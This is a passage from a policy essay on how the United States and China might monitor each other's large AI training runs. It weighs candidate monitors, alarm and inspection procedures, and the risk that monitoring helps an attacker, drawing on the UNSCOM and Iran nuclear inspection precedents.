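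Hiring would be difficult. By the same authors' figures, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits staff to seven years, a rule the authors think an AI agency shouldn't copy. They expect inspection methods to need constant revision because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the OPCW's 1997 procedures still largely work.

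The pay gap matters less for reading power meters and checking seals, which require electrical engineers and technicians whom an agency could probably afford. The agency would compete directly with AI companies only for people who can judge what a model might do. Wasil and colleagues draw a similar lesson about expertise from the IAEA and the OPCW, and add that both attract member states by helping them use nuclear energy or chemistry peacefully. Similar help with AI would do little to attract the two countries that lead in it.

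A new agency would also take a long time to set up. Governments signed the chemical weapons treaty in January 1993, but the OPCW did not open until 1997. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions the Financial Action Task Force as another precedent. Its member governments assess each other's controls on money laundering. The task force has no founding treaty, so a similar group for AI could start sooner, but periodic reviews of national rules would not reveal that a training run had just begun.

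Existing UN bodies don't solve the problem either. The IAEA knows how to run cameras and seals in suspicious countries, but it has little AI expertise, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against giving it the job. The UN's scientific panel on AI assesses evidence but has no inspectors. If a UN monitor reported a refusal to the Security Council, either the United States or China could veto a response.

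The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief describes a more modest role. Before training a highly capable model, a developer would notify its own government or a designated international body. The company supplying the chips would confirm that the notice existed before giving the developer access. This could work when a developer rents chips from another company, but Google and Meta train models in their own data centers, so they would be confirming their own notices.

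China has backed its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to create it in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). It will be based in Shanghai, and its stated aims are international cooperation and the safe, fair development of AI. China Daily mentions no inspection powers. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, acknowledges that some people in Washington policy circles see the organization as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. The Shanghai organization could help spread common technical standards among its members, but American companies seem very unlikely to admit its staff.

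### Government institutes and private evaluators

Government AI institutes have staff who already test advanced models, and they can reach officials quickly. But their ties to government make them hard for a rival state to trust. The American institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip export controls that China resents. In 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, worse than American ones on performance, cost and security. Whether or not that finding was right, Beijing would not choose the institute as a neutral monitor.

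Private evaluators such as METR have more experience inside AI companies than any official inspector. Their role in the United States is growing. On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading American companies signed a voluntary pact to use "independent auditors", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider using accredited private auditors, as well as government officials and the exporters themselves, to check where exported chips go and who uses them. They think the same methods could later help monitor international agreements.

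Private monitors have worked inside a rival state before. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic instruments near the main nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran, the critic of the IAEA's timetable, helped to lead the project. American scientists were soon recording there, while the two governments still could not agree on official monitoring. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests and wanted to prove it, and a government with something to hide would not have invited the monitors.

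Dividing the work seems more realistic than finding a single perfect monitor. Both governments could read the same sealed instruments through a joint center and call in outside specialists when they disagreed about what the readings meant. The problem of independence would remain mostly unsolved, but independence may matter less when both rivals see the same readings than when they rely on one inspector whom neither fully trusts.

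### From a sensor reading to a question

If a meter at the example site showed that nearly all 50,000 chips had started working in step, the two governments would need to have already agreed, in writing, on what happens next. The terms would have to mean the same thing in both languages, which is hard to achieve. Yuyuan Tantian's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), a Chinese state-media commentary, points out that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". It adds that Americans tend to mean catastrophe by serious AI risks, while Chinese officials tend to mean concrete harms from AI in use. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws the same lesson from nuclear verification, where definitions were very annoying and critical.

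The network that monitors nuclear tests sends its recordings to every member state. Seismic records reveal few secrets, but a second-by-second record from a data center may reveal a good deal about its operations. The raw data could instead stay in the host country, where a program approved by both sides would search them for signs of training and send only the result abroad. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques that would let the rival check the result without seeing the data. Some recent chips can already keep such a calculation confidential, though the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this protection would withstand every government.

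**Who may raise an alarm?** The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, leaves the final judgment on any event to its members. It would also require 30 of the 51 states on its council to approve an inspection of a suspicious site. Two rivals cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote, and if both had to approve each alarm, the state hosting the data center could block it. A duty officer applying written criteria could send an alarm within minutes, and so could software.

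In the Sinai, both sides received alarms at the same time. Telling the host first instead could clear up many false alarms before the rival heard about them. A 24-hour head start would matter little at the example site, where a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 46 days, but at a one-gigawatt site it would use up about a quarter of the time before the run reached that size. The rival might also suspect the host of using the day to hide evidence. Simultaneous notice avoids this suspicion, and false alarms do less harm if both sides are told only that the activity is unexplained. The new US-China incident channel might be able to carry such notices. According to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, understood in early October that the channel was already operating.

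The host could answer an alarm by filing a late notice, supplying network records for a check or admitting an inspector. It would need a deadline, and the deadlines in the chemical weapons treaty would be too generous. When a member of that treaty demands a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a place it suspects, the host gets at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors arrive in the country, then up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Those periods add up to five days, by which time a training run at a gigawatt site would have passed 10^26 FLOP. An AI host would need to prepare most of its answer in advance, for example by keeping records that the monitor could check on the same day.

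**What if the host refuses?** Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of AI verification stops at detection and doesn't settle how to respond. The best-known nuclear case is from 1993, when the IAEA asked to inspect two North Korean sites it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and soon announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported the matter to the Security Council. A deal to freeze the program came in October 1994, about 20 months after the request, but it didn't settle what had happened earlier.

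Neither the United States nor China would be easier to pressure than North Korea. The most credible penalty for a refusal may be for the other side to withhold its own data in return. It could do that without anyone's permission, but both governments would then lose information when they most need it. If they promised in advance to hold a call between ministers within a day or two of a refusal, the refusing side's minister might at least explain it.

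### An automatic trigger or an accusation

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want software to start inquiries automatically because governments are reluctant to make formal accusations. No state would then have to take the political risk. Members of the chemical weapons treaty have had the right to demand challenge inspections since 1997 and have never used it, although some have openly accused others of keeping or using chemical weapons. The researchers note that such formal challenges go unused when the suspected violator is backed by a great power.

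The argument is weaker for two great powers watching each other. Neither the United States nor China would need much courage to question the other. A US president might still hold back a few days before a trade deal, and an automatic notice would prevent that. But the greater danger may be too many accusations, since each one could get the accuser's engineers into a site they were curious about. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a three-quarters majority of the council can stop a frivolous inspection request within 12 hours. A bilateral agreement would need some other limit, such as the yearly quota that the INF Treaty set on opening missile canisters.

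An automatic trigger would also respond to false alarms, and in the earlier invented example the monitor raised about ten of them a year for each true one. Automatic questions at that rate would be a nuisance, but automatic inspections would bring a steady stream of foreign visitors to harmless sites, and the host would soon want to renegotiate. This suggests that software should send questions automatically, but people should decide whether to send inspectors.

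### What Chinese and Western researchers propose

In their paper for the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, Shih and colleagues begin with how a broad goal can become a concrete claim that somebody can check. Nobody can check the claim that an AI project is peaceful, but it might be possible to check that a data center has run no training job above 10^25 FLOP since June.

They discuss three approaches to checking such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. As the names suggest, the first would depend mainly on people with access, the second on evidence such as cryptographic proofs, and the third on the chips, meters and networks themselves. Shih and colleagues regard the three as complementary. The choice of monitor matters less for anything a proof or a sealed meter can settle, because the result doesn't depend on trusting the inspector. The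 UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise finds checks built into hardware most attractive where rivals can't agree on a third party. But it reports that while optimists expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, some pessimists think the task is impossible.

Someone also has to build the tools, and neither country will rely on equipment the other designed alone. Shih and colleagues therefore consider how to do research and development that both sides can trust. They see verification as a way to widen cooperation on shared risks and prepare for more capable AI systems that may require more ambitious measures.

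Joint research can leak secrets or help a rival build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger depends on the subject, and finds verification research among the more suitable ones. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts and thinks the technical work should begin even while a political agreement seems unlikely. Carnegie Endowment researchers prefer that the two countries start less intrusively, by comparing ways of testing models for dangerous abilities.

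Joint work of this kind has helped before. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada with their own equipment, and a month later American scientists did the same for a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan. The results helped settle a long dispute over how to measure explosions under a treaty that the two countries had signed in 1974 but had not yet ratified. The treaty took effect in 1990.

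There is some support for this on both sides. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on the Tsinghua center's website, argues for third-party tests and for tamper-evident records that don't rest with the developer alone. Neither the companies nor Dong can commit a government.

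### What the governments have said

Trump opposed AI regulation at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on November 19, but reports differ on what kind. In IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, he opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. In Anadolu's Turkish-language *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), he opposed "globalist" regulation. Rejecting "globalist" regulation would rule out an international agency but perhaps not a deal between two countries, whereas rejecting "robust" regulation would rule out strong rules from anyone. In both versions he said that the United States would not allow it. He also called AI "almost completely good" and said that its bad elements needed careful management.

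At their meeting the same day, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He had called for shared rules and technical standards in July. China has also been more willing than the United States to announce cooperation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that China presented the new AI dialogue as a formal result of the May summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement. But supporting coordination does not commit Xi to accepting inspections, and he has not publicly offered to let anyone into a Chinese data center. Yuyuan Tantian's commentary also warns that rules the United States wrote without China would struggle to win acceptance, which counts against any monitor designed in Washington.

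The British plan is the most detailed of the official positions. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Burnham's proposal for the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Under it, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, and developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts would check how developers managed those risks, and governments would prevent bad actors from getting AI. Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

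The announcement does not say who would choose the independent experts or whether they could enter a data center, and it does not mention watching for training runs. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the plan also needs support from both leading powers, and American support looks doubtful after Trump's speech in Shenzhen.

Governments have met this obstacle before by leaving whatever needed inspectors out of the agreement. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that allowed underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks. An essay in War on the Rocks recommends this episode to anyone designing limits on AI. Both countries went on testing underground for decades. The equivalent for AI would be a promise to announce large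 training runs, with no meter to check it.

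## Could monitoring help an attacker or hasten an attack?

A government might refuse a meter because it fears that the readings would help someone attack the data center, even if it has no training run to hide. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, writes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that openness may make rivals less suspicious and hostile but also tends to make them better able to attack. A warning system that leaked nothing could still do harm, because a frightened government might respond to an alarm by attacking.

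### What monitoring would reveal

| Information | What is already public | What monitoring could add |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Many of the largest sites | Smaller and less well-known sites |
| Capacity | Estimates from photographs and company announcements | Exact chip counts |
| Timing | Planned opening dates, often unreliable | When a large training run begins and how long it has lasted |
| Dependence on utilities | Some permits and statements by power companies | A continuous record of power use and cooling |
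| Trade secrets | Whatever companies choose to publish | Clues to training methods, or much more if inspectors see the work itself |

An attacker doesn't need a declaration to find a well-known data center. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Iran's Revolutionary Guard followed with a target list naming dozens of sites run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies, according to *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026). CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* points out that data centers, unlike data, cannot be moved, and that technology companies have no air defenses. Declaring a well-known site therefore adds little to its risk, but declaring an obscure one might add a lot.

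The timing of training runs is more sensitive, because outsiders can't reliably tell when a site is training an important model. An attacker would value that information. A warning system can't work without reporting that a large run has begun, even if its designers leave out chip counts or cooling records.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the collection edited at RAND, worry most about exposing secrets. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look so alike that inspectors would have to examine the work closely to tell them apart. That could reveal algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. This is a strong argument against a treaty that bans military AI, but a weaker one against a warning system, because the secrets would be at risk only during a later inquiry into what the run was for.

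Even limited observation can help a competitor. Arnold warns in AI Frontiers that little separates watching a rival's progress toward superintelligence from stealing the secrets to get there first. A host would want to know which of the two the monitor's employer intended.

### Inspectors and American intelligence in Iraq

Inspected states have had good reason to worry that monitoring could help an attacker. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The United States also used the commission to gather intelligence, though what is known about the extent of this still rests partly on press reports.

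In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that they had received intelligence about Iraq from the inspectors, but they called it a byproduct of the inspections and denied that they had worked with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam Hussein (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). A day later, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported, citing American and UN officials, that the United States had listened on and off for nearly three years to the coded radio messages of Saddam's innermost security forces, using equipment that inspectors had secretly installed. In 1996 and 1997 the inspectors carried ordinary commercial receivers, and the recordings went by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

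This eavesdropping was related to the inspectors' job of learning how Iraq hid banned weapons, because they suspected the security services of hiding them. But those services also protected Saddam, so the recordings could help a government that wanted to remove him.

A second operation, reported by The Washington Post in March 1999, is less certain. The Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the reported operation differed from the one Washington had confirmed because UNSCOM didn't know about it and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and the State Department would not comment on it directly. CBS News reported that the technicians got their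 chance when UNSCOM changed its system for watching distant sites by video camera.

Other claims have less support. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, alleged that an inspection team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during an attempted coup in June 1996 and might have orchestrated it. According to CBS News, The New York Times noted that Ritter didn't provide proof of every claim. There were also reports that data collected through UNSCOM helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. *Spies in UNSCOM*, an article in the partisan Australian newspaper Green Left, repeats those reports and quotes the analyst William Arkin on an "unprecedented intelligence bonanza from UNSCOM". Arkin's remark supports the claim that the intelligence shaped the bombing plan, but it doesn't show that an inspector's notes led to any particular target.

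UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied that it had spied or helped others spy. Confidants of the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, told reporters that Annan had seen convincing evidence that inspectors had helped others spy, according to press quotations collected by the Institute for Public Accuracy. The Arms Control Association judged that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. The inspectors had left just before the December bombing and never went back. A new UN body resumed inspections only in November 2002.

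An AI monitor would probably want cameras that send data to a distant office, like the equipment at the center of the March report. A neutral flag on the equipment would do little to reassure the host if a rival government's technicians installed and repaired it. The host would want to take apart an identical copy of every device and see everything that left the building. Some published designs allow this, including Cankaya's, which uses simple network taps and one-way links.

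### Attacks on inspected sites in Iran

The Iranian case raises a different worry, that a state can open its sites to inspectors and still have those sites bombed. The IAEA had lost some of its instruments in Iran by 2022, but its inspectors were still visiting the declared enrichment plants in 2025. The IAEA says they last checked Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium a few days before Israel began its air strikes on June 13. The United States joined the strikes on June 22. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

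People disagree about whether the agency helped the attackers, but nobody disputes that inspected sites were attacked or that the agency had planned a visit for the morning the war began. *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (Iran International, 2025) reports that the visit was part of checking the design of a new enrichment plant.

Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, wrote to the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, four times during the war. In the letters, reproduced in IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), he accused Grossi of ignoring warnings, failing to condemn the attacks and becoming an accomplice through inaction. The letters contain no accusation that the agency leaked information about the sites. Iran also complained that an agency report on Iranian breaches of nuclear obligations had given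 Israel a pretext. The agency's board had formally declared Iran in breach on June 12, the day before the attack.

The most serious accusation is that inspection data helped the attackers choose their targets. That November, Eslami said the first site hit was a plant making fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and that "information about this location was held only by the IAEA", according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility*.

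Grossi denied all of it. He said that treating the report as a green light for an attack was "absolutely absurd" and that the agency shares confidential inspection data with no state, according to UNN's *IAEA denies its report supported Israel's strike on Iran*. The Jerusalem Post reported that he called the leak allegation "lies" and said the attacked sites were well known to the public. That last claim fits the big enrichment plants better than the fuel plant Eslami singled out. But the leak remains an allegation, because Eslami's reported remarks include no evidence that only the agency knew of that plant, and Israel had its own sources. Israeli agents stole Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, and Israeli officials say much of what the agency knows came from it.

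The date of the board's finding is also weak evidence that it hastened the attack. Israel must have prepared such a large campaign well in advance, and a 60-day American deadline for a nuclear deal also expired on June 12. Even so, a host could reasonably conclude that an official finding against it might coincide with an attack, whatever the inspectors intended.

Inspectors lost most of their access because of the attacks. Iran suspended cooperation, agreed in September 2025 to a plan for restoring it, and abandoned the plan after the agency's board passed a critical resolution that November. In January 2026 Eslami said the agency must first clarify its position on the attacks, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, again during talks, and they bombed nuclear sites repeatedly in both wars, according to AFP's *Iran denounces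 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog* (2026). In June an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could return to the attacked sites only as part of a final peace deal, according to DW (2026).

Little had changed by November 2026. In the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Before the first war, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency is supposed to check such material every month but had not done so for about 17 months. It had also not seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared a day before the first war, and could not verify exactly where it was, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026).

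Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to Iranian state-run Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also points to an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

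Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and the United States is now among the governments complaining that nobody knows where Iran's enriched uranium is. An attack on a monitored data center would probably have a similar result. The attacker might destroy the chips, but it would also lose its best view of what the host did next. This gives a careful government a reason not to attack, though a similar risk didn't stop Israel or the United States.

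### Strike now, or wait?

Whether monitoring makes an attack less likely depends mostly on how much a worried government would reduce its opportunity to act by waiting for better evidence.

The numbers below are invented to compare striking now with waiting. Suppose a government thinks a rival's dangerous run, if completed, would cause it 100 units of harm. A strike would cause it 20 units of harm through retaliation and the risk of war. A strike now would have an 80 percent chance of stopping the run. If the government waits, the monitor will establish for certain whether the run is dangerous, and a strike then would have a 70 percent chance of stopping it. Let *p* be the government's current estimate of the chance that the run is dangerous.

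Striking now costs 20 units for certain, plus *p* × 20 for the times when the run is dangerous and the strike fails. Waiting costs nothing if the run is harmless. If it is dangerous, the government pays 20 for a strike and expects to lose another 30 because the strike may fail, which makes *p* × 50. The two are equal when

20 + 20*p* = 50*p*, or *p* = 67 percent.

Below that figure, it is better to wait. The next table repeats the calculation for a government that loses more by waiting.

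| Chance that a later strike would work | Striking now is better only if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| 70 percent | 67 percent |
| 40 percent | 33 percent |
| None | 25 percent |

In the last row, the warning comes too late to be useful, so the government is no better off than without a monitor. An early warning raises the threshold for an attack from 25 percent to 67 percent. This supports the argument for monitoring as reassurance, but only if the warning comes early enough.

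Monitoring can prevent attacks based on mere suspicion, but it can also help a government see when an attack has become worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, a first alarm was true 9 percent of the time and a confirmed alarm 82 percent. A strike is not worthwhile in any row of the table at 9 percent, but it is in every row at 82 percent.

The losses a government would suffer from attacking a nuclear power could prevent that attack. If a strike brought losses of 80 units instead of 20, it would never be worth making, even against a run that was certainly dangerous. The government could also avoid an attack by asking the host to stop. Suppose the monitor has confirmed the danger, and a strike would have a 70 percent chance of working if made immediately but only 40 percent if the government asked first. Asking first is still the better choice if the chance that the host would agree is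 above about 38 percent. If asking used up no useful time, it would always be worth trying first.

The host can make the same calculation. If it expects a confirmed alarm to bring a strike, it has reason to finish the run before anyone can confirm one, perhaps by using more chips at once. But a rushed run leaves the rival less to gain from waiting, which moves the rival down the table toward 25 percent. Arnold describes a similar spiral, in which each side expects the other to attack and so feels pressure to attack first. At a one-gigawatt site that can perform 10^26 FLOP in four days, the two sides would have almost no time for calm discussion.

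Real leaders don't calculate like this, and nobody knows the true costs. Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than what AI can do. China's leaders might also be content to let the United States develop the technology first and then copy it or put it to better use, in which case an alarm would give them no reason to attack. Delaney is more worried, and in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney estimates about a 60 percent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. Multiplying these guesses gives a 42 percent chance that China would both expect this loss and carry out such sabotage.

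### The RAND critique

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticized MAIM in March 2025, soon after its publication, largely because they thought it would make war more likely. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The threat isn't credible, he writes, because neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and it isn't obvious when to start one. A country that reached superintelligence quickly could also use it to block an attack meant to stop it, which gives both sides a reason to hurry.

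They worried most about misperception. Each government would watch the other's AI projects "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which might create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM gets the nuclear comparison backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to stay ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defense for aggression. In their view, the aggressor is the state that tries to gain complete dominance through superintelligence, and a rival that threatens sabotage is trying to preserve a balance of power. That may be a good moral answer, but it doesn't make a mistaken attack any less likely, because two governments can each be sure they are acting in self-defense.

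Monitoring that both sides agreed to would answer some of the critique. Better information would make it harder to mistake a chatbot for a bid for dominance, and written thresholds would reduce arguments over where the line is. But monitoring would not make a strike more practical or less dangerous. If each alarm came with a standing threat of sabotage, better instruments might only make both sides quicker to carry it out.

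Mazarr therefore proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each collects as much intelligence as it can, keeps up in AI, and makes its infrastructure harder to disable. Mazarr expects this to work because superintelligence should arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no single moment would make a strike look necessary. Progress has so far come in many steps, but they are coming faster. If AI took over most AI research, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a small lead might grow quickly enough to make a strike look necessary.

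### Limiting what an attacker learns

Several proposals and existing practices are meant to give a rival enough information for a warning but too little to help an attack. The simplest is to send a summary instead of raw data. For example, a program at the site can search the power readings and report only the result.

Summaries can still reach more readers than intended. In November 2026 the IAEA described its concerns about Isfahan in a confidential report to member states, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) made the contents public the same day. A host should assume that anything sent to dozens of governments will soon be public. An arrangement between two states would have fewer readers, but they would include the government the host feared most.

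A neutral body could filter the data and pass on only what both sides had agreed to share. The IAEA describes its own work this way, and Grossi's denial relies on that description. In Iraq, this filtering failed because UNSCOM, also a UN body, depended on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence, and one of those governments was collecting the data before UNSCOM could filter it.

Delaying reports is another protection, because an attacker can't use a report that arrives weeks after the event to choose when to strike. Long delays suit compliance verification, but a warning system needs reports sooner. If news of a run's start arrived a week late, the 50,000-chip site would still have 39 days left of the 46 it needs to perform 10^26 FLOP. A one-gigawatt site would have passed that total three days before the report arrived.

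Fast reporting could help an attacker, but the risk is limited because only the alarm has to be sent quickly. A list of sites and their capacities can be a year old and still be useful, and chip counts and maintenance records can wait for months. The alarm can be as short as a site's name and a statement that its activity is unexplained. An attacker would still want that message more than any other, so sending it quickly carries some risk however little it contains.

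### A promise not to attack

India and Pakistan have tried to deal with the fear of attack more directly. In the mid-1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. On December 31, 1988, the two countries signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else to do so. Every January 1, each gives the other a list of its installations, with their latitude and longitude, to make clear what the promise covers.

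India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every year since 1992, including after the Kargil war of 1999 and the fighting of May 2025. The lists revealed little, because each country already knew where most of the other's sites were. An attack would also risk retaliation against the attacker's own sites, and radiation from a damaged reactor could spread across the border. There are no inspections, and each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving something off the early lists.

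The agreement shows that two bitter rivals can keep up a declaration for decades if it requires little of them and covers both equally. It doesn't prove that such promises prevent attacks, because both countries also have nuclear weapons.

Iran had no comparable agreement with Israel or the United States. In a 2025 letter that the IAEA circulated, Iran cited resolutions by the agency's members against attacks on peaceful nuclear sites. It also cited a Security Council resolution condemning such attacks, passed in 1981 after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was also under IAEA safeguards. These resolutions did not protect Iran's plants. The United States and China are closer to India and Pakistan than to Israel and Iran, since each has nuclear weapons and many data centers that the other could threaten.

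A data center has less natural protection from attack than a reactor because damaging it releases no radiation. Grossi says nuclear sites should never be attacked because of the risk of a serious radiological accident. CSIS proposes that the United States declare it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the country. That would give an attacker more to lose. But Mueller doubts that the threat of equal damage would deter a country that was losing the AI race. Such a country might accept heavy losses to its own projects if the leader lost more.

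A pledge to leave declared data centers alone would also contradict MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage. If the pledge had no exceptions, a host could carry out the run its rival feared most at a declared site and refuse to discuss it. A pledge that lapsed when the host refused to answer would avoid this, but the host would then have to trust its rival to decide what counted as an answer.
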